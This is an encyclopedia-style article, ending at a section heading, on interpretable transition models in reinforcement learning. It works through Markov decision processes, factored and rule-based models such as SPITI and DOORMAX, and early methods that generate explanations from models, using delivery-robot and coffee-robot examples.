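# Interpretable transition models in reinforcement learning

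## What a transition model is and what makes one interpretable

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. The agent may steer a robot, play a game or time traffic lights. Some agents learn only how much reward each action tends to bring. Others also have a transition model, which describes how likely each next state is, given the current state and an action. These agents can plan, which means computing the consequences of an action before taking it. A transition model is interpretable when a person can follow its parts or its computation directly. People can then use the model to see why the agent chose an action.

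Work on other parts of the agent has been more common. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a list of open problems, reported no general method that made deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with large neural networks) both transparent and good at its task. Among other things, it called for interpretable models whose explanations capture the longer-term consequences of actions, and a transition model describes consequences. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers. Among those that explain an agent's behaviour as a whole, 88 make its rule for choosing actions readable and 49 do the same for some part of its environment. By Saulières's grouping, 30 of the 49 deal only with rewards or how states are described.

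### The Markov decision process

Researchers usually state the agent's problem as a Markov decision process. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) defines this process by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The transition function gives P(s'|s,a), the probability that action a in state s leads to the next state s'. "Markov" refers to the assumption that this probability depends only on the current state and action. Rewards are numbers and can be negative. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 received two steps from now counts as 8.1.

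Suppose a delivery robot at a loading bay can reach its customer by two routes. The short route runs over a steep ramp. The robot gets across with probability 0.9 and receives a reward of 10, or falls with probability 0.1 and receives a reward of −50. The long route is flat, and the robot always arrives and receives a reward of 8. Either trip ends the task. The starting state is "at the loading bay", the actions are the two routes, and the transition model consists of the probabilities 0.9 of crossing and 0.1 of falling on the short route, and a probability of 1 of arriving by the long route.

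A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. The action value or Q-value, Q(s,a), is the total future reward that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s and following its policy from then on. For a policy that picks one action per state, the Bellman equation ties each action value to the values one step later:

Q(s,a) = Σ P(s'|s,a) × [R(s,a,s') + γ Q(s',π(s'))]

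The sum runs over every possible next state s', and R is the reward for that step. For the short route, the sum has two terms, 0.9 × 10 and 0.1 × (−50), and there are no later rewards, so the route is worth 9 − 5 = 4. The long route is worth 8, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the long route.

### Values without a model, and planning with one

The robot could learn the same policy without estimating a probability. In Q-learning, a standard model-free method, the agent keeps one number for each state and action. After each step, as Saulières describes, it moves that number a fraction α of the way towards r + γ max Q(s',a'), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state. After many trips with a small α, the number for the short route hovers near 4 and the number for the long route settles at 8.

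These two values rank the routes correctly, but they don't show why the robot avoids the ramp. A route that always gave a reward of 4 would have the same value as the ramp, and so would one that gave 5 nine times in ten and −5 otherwise. Only the transition model, read together with the rewards, shows that the robot avoids the ramp because of a one-in-ten chance of a heavily penalized fall.

Planning computes the values from the model. Moerland and colleagues define a model by its reversible access, which means the agent can query any state and action in any order and restart from the same state as often as needed. Acting in the world is irreversible because the agent must continue from wherever its last action left it. *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* (2020) describes the advantage of planning as the ability to backtrack. A planner can go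 back from a bad line of moves and try another, but a robot lying at the foot of the ramp cannot.

Models also differ in what they return. *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2020) separates models that give a probability distribution over next states from models that return one possible next state per query, drawn at random. Value iteration, which recomputes the value of every state until the values settle, uses the distribution. Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of simulated moves from the present state, works with random draws. The difference also matters to human readers. In a simulator, the robot may correctly fall on one trip in ten, but the figure 0.1 may appear nowhere in it, and the reader would have to run it many times and count the falls to estimate the risk.

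### Where the model comes from, who uses it and who can read it

Three questions about a transition model are easy to confuse, but answering one does not answer the others: whether designers supplied the model or the agent learned it, whether the agent uses it, and whether a person can read it.

In chess and Go the rules of the game supply the model. They fix the next position exactly, so a program can look many moves ahead without its predictions going astray. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, plans with these rules and learns only its policy and its values. Dyna, a design that Richard Sutton published in 1991, learns the model too. The simplest way to learn one, which Moerland and colleagues give for problems with separate, countable states, is to keep a tally. If n(s,a,s') is the number of times that action a in state s led to s', the estimate is

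P(s'|s,a) = n(s,a,s') / (number of times the agent took a in s)

Such a table is easy to read when it is small, but it soon becomes impractically large as variables are added. Twenty yes-or-no variables make about a million states, so the table needs about a trillion entries for each action, one for every pair of state and next state. Researchers therefore turned to more compact forms, such as factored models, which hold one small model for each state variable, and latent world models, which are neural networks that predict in a learned numerical code instead of named variables.

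Learning a model also introduces errors, which planning can magnify. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that these errors are particularly harmful when the model is used inside an optimisation process. A planner searches for the action with the highest predicted value, so it tends to choose actions whose value the model overestimates.

Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021) note in *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* that an interpretable model may be used by the agent to make decisions, or only by a separate procedure that explains them. Designers who have a model need not give all of it to the agent. The abstract policy graph, which Topin and Veloso proposed in 2019, is used only to explain the agent's decisions. As Saulières describes it, the procedure for building the graph takes a finished policy, its value function and a record of the agent's interactions.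 It groups similar states, labels each group with the action the agent takes there, and draws arrows between groups, each marked with the probability of passing from one to the other.

Some cases fall in between. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* distinguishes methods that plan with a learned model from methods that use the learned model to speed up policy training. An agent trained the second way may not consult its model when it acts, and its policy may conflict with the model. Someone who reads the model learns what the agent trained on, but still has to check whether the policy follows from the model.

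### Grades of interpretability

Glanois and colleagues treat interpretability as a passive quality of a model. They treat explainability as active, in that an external procedure, usually run after training, produces an account of what the trained model does, called a post-hoc explanation. They add that both notions depend on the observer, since an engineer, an end user and a legislator may each find different things intelligible. They mostly take the engineer's perspective.

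Lipton's essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes three notions that help in judging how interpretable a model is. A model is simulatable if a person can work through it by hand. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation makes intuitive sense on its own. The third notion, algorithmic transparency, concerns the learning method rather than the resulting model. A model's type does not settle whether it is simulatable or decomposable. A very deep decision tree is too large for a person to simulate, while a neural network with a few hidden units may be small enough, and a simple formula over obscure engineered inputs is not decomposable.

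The survey grades eighteen kinds of transition model. It rates one as simulatable, the decision tree, in the form that Degris, Sigaud and Wuillemin used in 2006. A decision tree is a series of questions about the state that ends in a prediction. Twelve kinds are decomposable, such as Diuk, Cohen and Littman's 2008 object-oriented representation. It describes the world as objects and states the effects of actions through the relations between them, so a reader can check each effect separately. The other five, all neural, are partly decomposable. For example, the interaction networks that Battaglia and colleagues introduced in 2016 operate on a graph of objects. A reader can see which objects the model keeps apart and which pairs it connects, but the calculation inside each part is opaque.

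These grades are approximate judgements. The survey's table lists the Degris tree as simulatable, while its text describes the same transition model as decomposable. The middle grade is also very broad, covering rules in first-order logic, a physics engine and a Gaussian process, which is a statistical method that predicts from stored data. A layperson who could follow the rules would probably understand little of the Gaussian process. *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also uses Lipton's notions, but offers no formal measure because such measures may be subjective and may vary between environments.

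Many of these models were not built mainly for explanation. Saulières lists 33 works whose environments are at least partly readable by design, and 18 of them had another main purpose. Glanois and colleagues mention other reasons to want structure, such as learning from less data and carrying knowledge over to new tasks.

A legible transition model can still be inaccurate. In *Model-based Policy Optimization using Symbolic World Model* (2024), a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) generated the transition model as mathematical expressions. These expressions resembled an environment's true dynamics only when the transformer had been trained on that environment's dynamics.

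### When the agent's own model is wrong

Suppose the delivery robot learned its model by counting, and it recorded one fall in 100 trips over the ramp. Its model then puts the risk of a fall at 0.01, when the true risk is 0.1. The robot values the short route at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 50 = 9.4, which is more than the 8 it expects from the long route, so it takes the ramp. This is the right choice given its model, but the true average reward for the short route is 4, half that of the long route. The robot would make the same mistake with any estimate below about 3.3%, because at a risk of p the short route is worth 10 − 60p, which exceeds 8 when p is below 1/30.

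A person who can read the model and knows the ramp will see at once that the risk of 0.01 is wrong. The action value alone would not locate the error, because a robot with the correct risk of 0.1 but a wrong payment of 16 would also compute 0.9 × 16 − 5 = 9.4, and that fault needs a different repair. If the risk had really been 0.1 during those 100 trips, the chance of seeing at most one fall would be about 3 in 10,000, so an engineer should suspect that the trips were not typical; perhaps they all took place in dry weather. With a shorter record, luck alone could explain the error. At a risk of 0.1, there is a 35% chance of no falls in ten trips, and the counting rule would then give a risk of zero.

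All this depends on the reader knowing something about ramps. To anyone else, 0.01 looks like a perfectly good reason for a bad choice.

Suppose instead that a separate program explains the robot's choice using its own accurate model. With the true risk of 0.1, it computes 4 for the ramp and 8 for the long route, which favors the long route, but the robot took the ramp. The program can report that the choice was poor, but it can't explain why the robot made it, because the cause was a number that exists only in the robot's model. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced a decision. In this case the more accurate model produces the less faithful explanation, though people still need the accurate model to judge whether the robot chose well.

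### From a readable model to a readable decision

An agent's decisions can be hard to understand even when it plans with a readable and correct model. Glanois and colleagues point out that a whole agent is simulatable only if its inputs, rewards and decision procedure are simple too. Because this is hard to achieve in practical problems, they prefer to grade the parts separately. AlphaZero, for example, plans with the rules of chess, which fit on a few pages, and anyone can check that a given move leads to a given position. But the program searches a great many positions to pick a move, guided by learned estimates, so a person can know the rules by heart without knowing why it chose that one.

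The number of possible histories also grows quickly for the delivery robot. One delivery has three: the robot crosses the ramp, falls on it, or goes the long way round. Ten deliveries in a row have 3^10 = 59,049 histories, and twenty have about 3.5 billion. As long as the deliveries do not affect one another, a person can check just one. But if every fall weakens the robot for the rest of the day, the right choice now depends on the choices still to come. A planner can condense all those histories into a table of values, but the table does not show a person the reasons for those values.

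Some designs make an agent's high-level plan interpretable but not the low-level policy that carries it out. Glanois and colleagues describe a 2018 design by Zhang and colleagues in which users define a set of yes-or-no attributes of the world. The agent learns a model that predicts whether its low-level policy can get from one combination of attributes to another, and a planner strings these steps together to reach a goal. If such an agent controlled a robot arm, a person could see from the plan why the arm clears a block away before it starts to stack, but not why it swings left to do so.

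## Decision trees, rules and objects as models of the environment, 1989 to 2010

A full table of transition probabilities treats every state as unrelated to every other, but most actions change very little. For example, a robot picking up an umbrella does not affect whether its owner has coffee. From the late 1980s, researchers used such regularities to write much smaller transition models, which agents could learn from less experience and people could often read.

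### One small model for each variable

Each small model in a factored model predicts the next value of one variable from a few variables of the present state, called its parents. With variables x1, …, xn, the transition probability is then a product:

P(s'|s,a) = P(x1'|parents of x1', a) × … × P(xn'|parents of xn', a)

The usual way to draw such a model is a dynamic Bayesian network, which Dean and Kanazawa introduced in 1989. One column lists the variables at the current step, a second lists them at the next step, and arrows run from each parent to the variables it influences. The arrows alone show what an action's effects can depend on.

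Storing probabilities for each variable given its parents takes far fewer numbers than a full transition table. Ten yes-or-no variables make 1,024 states. A full table for one action has a row for each state, and each row holds 1,024 probabilities that must add up to 1, so 1,023 of them are free. The table therefore needs 1,024 × 1,023 = 1,047,552 numbers per action. If each variable has three parents, the parents can take eight combinations of values, and each combination needs one number, the probability that the variable will be true. Ten variables then need at most 80 numbers.

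A standard test problem is the coffee robot, which must buy coffee at a café and bring it to its owner. If it goes out in the rain without an umbrella, it gets wet. The version in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019) has six yes-or-no variables (whether the owner has coffee, whether the robot has it, rain, wetness, location and umbrella) and four actions (move, buy, deliver and get the umbrella).

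Decision trees shrink the separate models further. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) describes a robot that moves between several places and delivers coffee on request. The table that predicts whether a request is still open after an attempted delivery has 20 rows, one for each combination of the parents' values. Most rows repeat one another because a delivery can succeed only if the robot has coffee and is in the user's office. A decision tree can replace the 20 rows with three questions, which ask whether a request is open, whether the robot has coffee and whether it is in the office. If all three answers are yes, the request stays open with probability 0.05. The tree stops at the first "no" and predicts that the request's status will not change.

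The product formula can assign probability to impossible outcomes. Suppose a successful delivery always takes the coffee from the robot and gives it to the owner. Separate models would give a 95% chance that the owner has the coffee and a 5% chance that the robot still has it, and multiplying them gives a 4.75% chance that both have the same cup. Designers can avoid this by adding arrows between variables in the second column, but then the variables can no longer be modeled separately and the model is harder to learn.

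### Planning without listing the states

In *Stochastic Dynamic Programming with Factored Representations*, Boutilier, Dearden and Goldszmidt (2000) adapted standard planning methods to work directly on trees. Their planner also stores state values in a tree and computes one value for each leaf instead of one for each state.

Suppose the coffee robot's reward depends only on whether its owner has coffee. The first value tree then has a single test. To find the value of delivering, the planner replaces that test with the tree that predicts whether the owner will have coffee after a delivery. This tree tests whether the owner already has coffee, whether the robot has it and where the robot is. It doesn't test rain, wetness or the umbrella, so its four leaves cover all 64 states. The planner repeats the substitution for every action and every further step ahead, and the best action at each leaf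 gives the policy, which is also a tree. A person can see at once from such a policy that a decision does not depend on the weather.

The trees can grow large, because each step of planning can add variables. Boutilier and colleagues constructed one problem, Expon, as a worst case. *Approximate Value Trees in Structured Dynamic Programming* (Boutilier and Dearden, 1996) had already proposed pruning the trees so that each leaf gives a range of values instead of an exact one. *SPUDD* (Hoey, St-Aubin and colleagues, 1999) replaced trees with decision diagrams, in which identical branches share one copy. It solved problems with up to 63 million states, and its diagrams needed up to thirty times fewer nodes than trees did.

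### SDYNA learns the trees from experience

These planners need someone to supply the model. *Learning the Structure of Factored Markov Decision Processes in Reinforcement Learning Problems* (Degris, Sigaud and Wuillemin, 2006) introduced SDYNA, a factored variant of Sutton's Dyna. It is designed for agents that know which variables describe the state but not which of them influence which. Its implementation, SPITI, learns the model as decision trees. Glanois and colleagues graded this model as simulatable.

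SPITI keeps one tree for each combination of variable and action. All the trees start empty, which amounts to assuming that no variable's next value depends on anything. The agent then repeats four steps:

1. It observes the state, looks up the value of each action in its value trees and takes the best one. With a small probability (0.1 in the experiments) it picks an action at random instead.
2. It observes the next state and the reward.
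3. For each variable, it adds a training example to the tree for that variable and the action it took. The example pairs the whole previous state with the variable's new value. A separate tree learns the rewards in the same way.
4. It runs one round of tree-based value iteration on the current model, which updates the action values.

In step 3, SPITI decides whether to split a leaf using the chi-squared statistic, which measures how far two sets of outcomes differ. It picks the question with the highest value and adds it only if that value exceeds a threshold. Suppose the robot has made 40 trips without an umbrella, half of them in the rain, and it got wet on 18 of the rainy trips and 2 of the dry ones. Chi-squared is 25.6, so with a threshold of 7.88 SPITI adds a question about rain to the tree for wetness. If rain made no difference, a value above 7.88 would occur about once in 200 tests.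 Suppose also that the robot carried coffee on 20 of the trips and got wet on 11 of those and 9 of the others. Chi-squared is then only 0.4, so SPITI doesn't add a question about coffee.

The same researchers tested this method in a companion paper, *Chi-square Tests Driven Method for Learning the Structure of Factored MDPs* (2006). Their larger problem, Process Planning, simulates a factory that makes components of high or low quality. It has 17 variables, 14 actions and 1,835,008 combinations of state and action. SPITI reached a near-optimal policy in about 2,000 steps, while a version of Dyna-Q, which stores its model as a table, began to improve only after 4,000. SPITI's transition model levelled off at fewer than 700 nodes, but the table had about 2,500 entries and was still growing. In the coffee robot problem, structure made little difference. Both agents soon acted almost optimally,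 and the trees had about 90 nodes, compared with 128 table entries.

The 700 nodes are spread over 238 trees, one for each combination of 17 variables and 14 actions. The average tree therefore has fewer than three nodes, or roughly one question and two answers. A person can easily check any one tree, but it is harder to see how all 238 combine over a long plan.

On both problems, a high threshold at least halved the number of nodes and made the policies only slightly worse. On a deliberately noisy problem with eight variables, the same record of experience produced more than 9,000 nodes at a low threshold and fewer than 300 at a high one. The smaller model was easier to read and also led to the better policy. The extra questions in the large trees probably fitted noise, and each one also split the data into smaller samples.

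Degris and colleagues also kept the agent's experience at 4,000 random steps while enlarging the problem from 64 combinations of state and action to almost 21 million. The model's accuracy fell, but only in proportion to the number of variables. All of these problems had structure that trees could capture, and most came from earlier work on factored planning, so the results show the method's benefit when such structure exists.

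### Rules about objects in a blocks world

A factored model needs a separate variable for every fact about every object, so what it learns about putting block A on block B does not apply to block C. Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling (2007), in *Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains*, used rules that apply to any object of the right kind. They tested them in a physics simulation of a table, cubes of various sizes and an unreliable gripper, where piles sometimes fall over.

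They called the rules noisy deictic rules. A deictic reference picks out an object by its relation to the action, such as "the block under the one I am lifting". One of their illustrations, put into words, is this:

```
Action:     pick up X
Reference:  Y is the block that X is on
Context:    the hand is empty; the height of Y is below 10
Outcomes:   0.7  X is in the hand and no longer on Y; Y is clear
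            0.1  nothing changes
            0.2  noise
```

The rule applies only if the reference fits exactly one object. Anything not listed in an outcome stays the same. Each outcome is a set of changes that happen together, so the rule avoids predicting that a cup is in two places at once. The noise outcome covers everything too rare or too messy to describe, such as the many ways a tower can collapse. A default rule with only two outcomes, no change and noise, handles situations that no other rule covers.

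Noise keeps the rules short but leaves some outcomes undescribed. The rule above gives a 0.2 chance that something else will happen, without specifying what. The planner still needs an estimate of that outcome's value, which Pasula and colleagues set to 75% of the value of staying in the same state. They acknowledge that this is crude, because a collapsing tower is bad if the goal is a tall stack but good if the goal is to get every block onto the table.

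To learn the rules, the program searches for a set R with the highest score:

S(R) = Σ log P(s'|s,a) − α × (number of statements in the rules)

The sum runs over the training examples, and α was 0.5 in the experiments. The first part rewards rules that make the observed results likely, and the second penalizes long rules. If a rule treats a result as noise, the score uses a fixed probability of 0.0000001 for the state that followed.

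The search starts with only the default rule. Eleven operators generate possible changes, such as adding a rule for an unexplained example, dropping a condition or adding a reference to another object. For each one, the program works out a set of outcomes and fits their probabilities. It then makes the change that raises the score most, and stops when no change raises it.

Pasula and colleagues work through an example with three attempts to put a block on block B1. In two of them, another block was already on B1, and the held block landed once on that block and once on the table. In the third, B1 was clear and the held block landed on it. At first, all three results count as noise and each contributes −7 (using base-10 logarithms), so the score is −21. The program then adds a single rule for all three attempts. This rule can refer to B1 and the table but not to the block on top of B1, so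 one landing still counts as noise, and the score is −10.443. Adding a reference to that block limits the rule to the two attempts in which the block exists and raises the score to −10.102. A second rule, for when B1 is clear, raises it to −4.602. Of the 4.602 points lost, 4 come from the eight statements in the two rules and the rest from the two uncertain landings. At each step, the search makes the change that most improves the score, so it can miss a better set of rules that it could reach only by first lowering the score.

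According to one rule that the program learned from the simulator, when the gripper tries to pick up a small block that sits on another block, it lifts both with probability 0.8 and otherwise separates them. An engineer who read this rule could widen the gripper's clearance or tell the planner to avoid small blocks.

The planner's reward was the average height of the blocks. Doing nothing earned 9.2, and a person directing the gripper averaged 16.2. With the learned rules, the planner came close to the person's result. When Pasula and colleagues removed the noise outcomes or left out concepts such as the height of a stack, it did about as well as doing nothing. Without deictic references, it attempted no actions.

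Rules restricted to general variables clearly failed in one case. In a simpler delivery world, drivers who set out on foot sometimes ended up at a random neighbouring location. The general rules could not express this, and rules that named specific places eventually predicted it better.

### Exploring with a model that can return "I don't know"

Pasula and colleagues made their training examples by arranging objects at random, biasing the arrangements so that about half of the actions had a chance to change something. But an agent learning on its own sees only the states its actions lead to, so a wrong belief can keep it from the experience that would correct it.

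*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) gives a small example in which an agent repeatedly travels to a goal by one of three paths. The cost of each stretch is a weighted sum of three known features, but the agent doesn't know the weights. It tries the middle path, which costs 13. Its observations are consistent with all three weights being 1, which would make the other paths cost 14 each. An agent that acts on this guess takes the middle path forever, although the top path costs only 12. A more careful learner works out which costs follow from its observations. It finds that the cost of one feature on the top path could be anything, so it tries that path and discovers the lower cost.

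Li and colleagues turned this into a general requirement called "knows what it knows", or KWIK. For every input, the learner must either predict accurately or return "I don't know" and then observe the result. It may return "I don't know" only up to a fixed number of times. With high probability, all of its predictions must be within a chosen margin of the correct value.

The "I don't know" answers help with exploration because the planner can treat every unknown transition as if it led to the best possible reward, as Brafman and Tennenholtz's Rmax algorithm does. The agent then heads for places it knows too little about, where it either does well or learns something. The limit on the number of "I don't know" answers also limits how often it has to learn. If that limit grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so does the number of steps on which the agent does substantially worse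 than the best policy. SPITI, which explores by occasionally acting at random, has no such guarantee.

The requirement takes more experience to meet when outcomes are random. By the bound that Li and colleagues derive for a biased coin, the delivery robot would need 738 trips over its ramp to estimate the risk of a fall to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. A full table needs estimates like this for every combination of state, action and next state. A factored model needs them only for the combinations of each variable's parents, so it requires much less experience. If the agent doesn't know the parents, it can treat each possible set as a hypothesis and discard the sets that predict badly.

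### Taxi and Pitfall

Diuk, Cohen and Littman (2008), in *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, combined this kind of exploration with a model made of objects. In their main example, Taxi, a taxi on a grid has to collect a passenger and drive to a destination. The taxi, the passenger, the destination and each of the 26 walls are objects with attributes such as position. Relations connect the objects. For instance, touchN(taxi, wall) is true if a wall lies directly north of the taxi. The model is a list of conditions and effects. If the taxi drives north, its y coordinate rises by 1 when touchN is false, and nothing changes when touchN is true. The same conditions and effects apply to every wall, regardless of its position.

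Their algorithm, DOORMAX, finds the conditions by comparing cases. It writes seven facts about the state as a string of ones and zeros. The string 1001001 describes a taxi that has walls to the north and west and the passenger on board. Suppose this taxi drives east and its x coordinate changes from 2 to 3. The action may have added 1 to x or set x to 3, so the algorithm keeps both possibilities. The taxi now has no wall to its west, so its string is 1000001. It drives east again and x becomes 4, which fits "add 1" but not "set to 3". The two strings differ only in the digit for the western wall, so the algorithm replaces that digit with a star, giving 100*001, to show that a wall to the west doesn't affect driving east.

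Diuk and colleagues prove a limit on how often DOORMAX returns "I don't know" for each action and attribute. With seven facts, at most two different effects and two types of effect, the limit is 35. But this limit counts only steps on which something changes, and in the worst case the agent could make exponentially many fruitless attempts before it sees the effect it needs. The algorithm also assumes the world is deterministic, so it could not learn the ramp's one-in-ten risk of a fall.

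Diuk and colleagues compared DOORMAX with Factored Rmax, which explores in a similar way but uses a factored model. They gave Factored Rmax the correct parents in advance. For each agent, they counted the steps it took to learn an optimal policy for six test situations and averaged the counts over 100 runs.

| | 5 × 5 grid | 10 × 10 grid | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 500 | 7,200 | 14.40 times |
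| Steps, Factored Rmax | 1,676 | 19,866 | 11.85 times |
| Steps, DOORMAX | 529 | 821 | 1.55 times |
| Time per step, Factored Rmax | 43.59 ms | 306.71 ms | 7.03 times |
| Time per step, DOORMAX | 13.88 ms | 293.72 ms | 21.16 times |

Factored Rmax has to learn the effect of driving east separately for each square, because any square might have a wall beside it, whereas DOORMAX learns about walls once for all squares. On the large grid, the two algorithms took almost the same computing time per step, but DOORMAX needed far fewer steps. It finished in about four minutes of computing, compared with more than an hour and a half for Factored Rmax.

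Pitfall, a 1982 Atari video game, was a harder test. The agent had to get a running man across the first screen, past a hole and a log. A program identified objects by clusters of colour and passed their positions to DOORMAX. The agent learned an optimal policy in 494 actions, some of them exploring below ground. When Diuk and colleagues restarted the game, the man crossed the screen in 94 actions, the fewest possible.

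The learned model includes entries that anyone who has seen the game can check. For example, walking right into a wall has no effect, and pressing "up" on a ladder changes the man's height by 8 units. Jumping right while facing right moves him 214 units. The only condition listed for this entry is his direction, so a reader might ask what happens if a wall is in the way.

### What people had to supply

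There is strong evidence that structure reduces the experience an agent needs. SPITI beat a table on a large problem, and DOORMAX beat an agent that knew the right parents. The evidence that knowledge transfers to new problems is weaker. A rule about any block X applies to blocks the agent has never seen, and an entry about walls applies to any grid. But the Taxi results compare learning on a small grid with learning on a large one, and don't show an agent reusing its model from one grid on the other.

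In each case, people chose the terms the agent could use to describe its world. Degris and colleagues gave SPITI its variables. Pasula and colleagues read the relation "on" from the simulator's internal state, and they say that this sidesteps the difficult step from pixels to predicates. Diuk and colleagues chose the classes of object and defined the relations. To move from Taxi to Pitfall, they had to add diagonal versions of "touch" because the old relations could not properly represent stepping on and off ladders.

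Rules can fail to help if their terms are poorly chosen. The blocks-world planner gained almost nothing from its rules when they had no term for the height of a stack. The KWIK guarantee also requires that the learner can represent the real environment exactly. Szita and Szepesvári (2011) call this a major limitation in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*. If the environment doesn't fit, the learner can make wrong predictions without ever returning "I don't know".

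Some of this work can be automated. Pasula's program started with only "on" and "table" and learned definitions for a block being clear, in the hand or at the top of a stack. Vigorito and Barto (2009), in *Incremental Structure Learning in Factored MDPs with Continuous States and Actions*, extended structure learning to continuous variables. Much later, *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* started the coffee robot with one action, moving, and one variable, whether its owner has coffee. An expert told it about the rest when it performed badly, and it still found the best policy. But an expert who tolerated small mistakes never mentioned fetching the umbrella, because the robot was already doing well enough. That robot's model therefore left out the umbrella, and a reader could not tell from the model alone that anything was missing.

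The terms people supplied also did much to make these models readable. Pasula's program invented another useful relation, but could define it only by the formula "Y is clear and Y is on X". The researchers had to read the formula and name it "onclear". This is easy for a few relations, but would be a lot of work for a program that invents hundreds. The researchers measured reward, accuracy, steps and size, but did not test whether people could use the models to understand an agent. Explanations for human readers were computed from factored models in separate work.

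## The first explanations computed from a model, 2008 to 2018

People who can read a model still can't follow how a planner uses it to choose an action, because the calculation covers too many possible futures. Khan, Poupart and Black argue in *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies* that people only need to check the transition probabilities and rewards that go into the calculation, since its steps just apply well-known rules of probability and utility. Several groups therefore wrote programs that pick out the few facts in a model that matter to a decision and put them into words.

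### The variable that matters most

*Policy Explanation in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues, 2008) describes a training system for power-plant operators. In a simulated emergency, the water level in a tank called the drum becomes unstable, and the trainee must adjust valves to return it to a safe level. A planner computes the best action from a model with four variables: drum pressure, steam flow, feed-water flow and power generation. An expert had written explanations for the system by hand, each beginning with the variable that mattered most at that moment. For example, the expert's reason for closing the feed-water valve was that the plant was generating no power.

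Elizalde and colleagues automated the choice of this variable with two rules. The first changes one variable at a time, holds the others fixed and measures how much the value of the state changes. The second counts how many of these changes would alter the best action. On 30 states, the rules generally agreed with the expert, and the first rule gave more specific answers. A companion paper, *Integrating Probabilistic and Knowledge-Based Systems for Explanation Generation*, used the second rule to break ties and matched the expert in all ten cases tried.

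They also ran an experiment with ten people. Those who received explanations during training later did significantly better at controlling the plant without help. But these were the expert's own explanations, so the result doesn't show that the automatic ones work as well. The rules also pick out only a fact about the present, so a trainee learns that power generation matters but not what happens if the valve is left open.

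### Value as a count of expected visits

Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, based their explanations on consequences many steps ahead. They started from a different way of writing a policy's value. The Bellman equation works one step at a time, but the same value is also a sum over states:

V(s0) = Σ λ(s) × R(s,π(s))

Here s0 is the present state, and λ(s) is the expected number of visits to state s if the agent starts in s0 and follows the policy π. Later visits count for less, as later rewards do. The transition model determines the visits:

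λ(s') = [1 if s' is s0, otherwise 0] + γ Σ P(s'|s,π(s)) × λ(s)

If γ = 0.9 and the agent is certain to visit a state exactly twice, one step and three steps from now, that state has λ = 0.9 + 0.729 = 1.629.

A sum over millions of states is no easier to read than the original calculation, so Khan and colleagues group the states by the reward they give. Each group's expected number of visits, multiplied by its reward, is one term of the value. The program can turn any term into a sentence by filling in a template with the kind of state the action is likely to lead to and roughly how many times. The templates leave out the rewards, because a reward that only expresses a preference means little to most people.

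One true sentence of this kind may not justify an action. A worse action can also be the likeliest way to reach some well-rewarded state. Khan and colleagues therefore call an explanation sufficient if its terms alone prove that the action is best, even when every omitted term takes its worst possible value. If E is the set of terms in the explanation, its guaranteed value is

V(E) = Σ (terms in E) λ × r + Σ (terms left out) λ × r_min

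where r is the reward for a term and r_min is the lowest reward that its reward variable can give. The explanation is sufficient if V(E) is higher than the action value of every alternative. It is minimal if no smaller set of terms would do. To find one, the program calculates how much each term would add to V(E), which is λ × (r − r_min), and adds terms in descending order until the total passes the value of the second-best action.

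### A worked case

In a small example from *Explaining Automated Policies for Sequential Decision Making* (Poupart, Khan and Black, 2010), a student earns a reward of 100 for completing six elective courses and another 100 for covering three subject areas. Failing either requirement earns nothing. Rewards are not discounted and each requirement counts once, so the expected visit counts are probabilities.

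| | Recommended courses | Second-best courses |
|---|---|---|
| Completes six courses | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Covers three areas | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Expected reward | 162 | 93 |

With no terms included, the guaranteed value is 0. Adding the term for covering three areas raises it to 95, which is more than 93, so the program stops. The student reads one sentence, which gives a 0.95 chance of covering the three areas. The term for completing six courses would add only 67, so it would not be enough alone.

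The explanation omits the requirement to complete six courses, although it accounts for 42 points of the 69-point gap between the two sets of courses. The requirement to cover three areas accounts for only 27. The method picks the term that contributes most to the value of the recommended action, but that term may not be the main reason for preferring the action. The proof also depends on the figure of 93, which the student never sees.

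The delivery robot example shows how the method handles penalties. The long route is worth 8 and the ramp is worth 4. Suppose the designer stores the rewards as two variables, one for payment (10 by the ramp, 8 by the long route, 0 for no delivery) and one for falls (−50 for a fall, 0 otherwise). With every term omitted, the long route has a guaranteed value of −50, because the program must treat a fall as certain. Including the term for staying upright raises this value to 0, still below the ramp's 4, and adding the payment term raises it to 8. The explanation therefore needs two sentences, one about falling and one about payment.

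If the designer stores the same rewards as a single variable with the values 10, 8 and −50, the explanation needs only one sentence, stating that the long route is the only action likely to get the robot to its customer by the long route. This is true and, by the definition, sufficient, but it omits the risk that determines which route is better.

Khan and colleagues prove that adding a constant to the rewards or multiplying them by a positive number leaves the explanation unchanged, but regrouping them can change it. They also suggest that a reader can tell from the explanation when an action avoids a dead end, because the action rarely leads to that low-reward outcome. However, a term with the lowest reward adds nothing to V(E), so a minimal explanation never includes it. The reader learns about the danger only if the designer gave safety a separate term, as in the two-variable version.

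The standard wording can also hide the difference. The program describes an action as the only one likely to lead to an outcome if it has at least twice as many expected visits as the action with the next most. If its expected visits are the highest by a smaller margin, the program uses a template in which they are "as high" as any other action's. The robot stays upright with probability 1 on the long route and 0.9 on the ramp, so the program would use the second wording, and the reader would not learn that the ramp is riskier.

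### Course advice and handwashing

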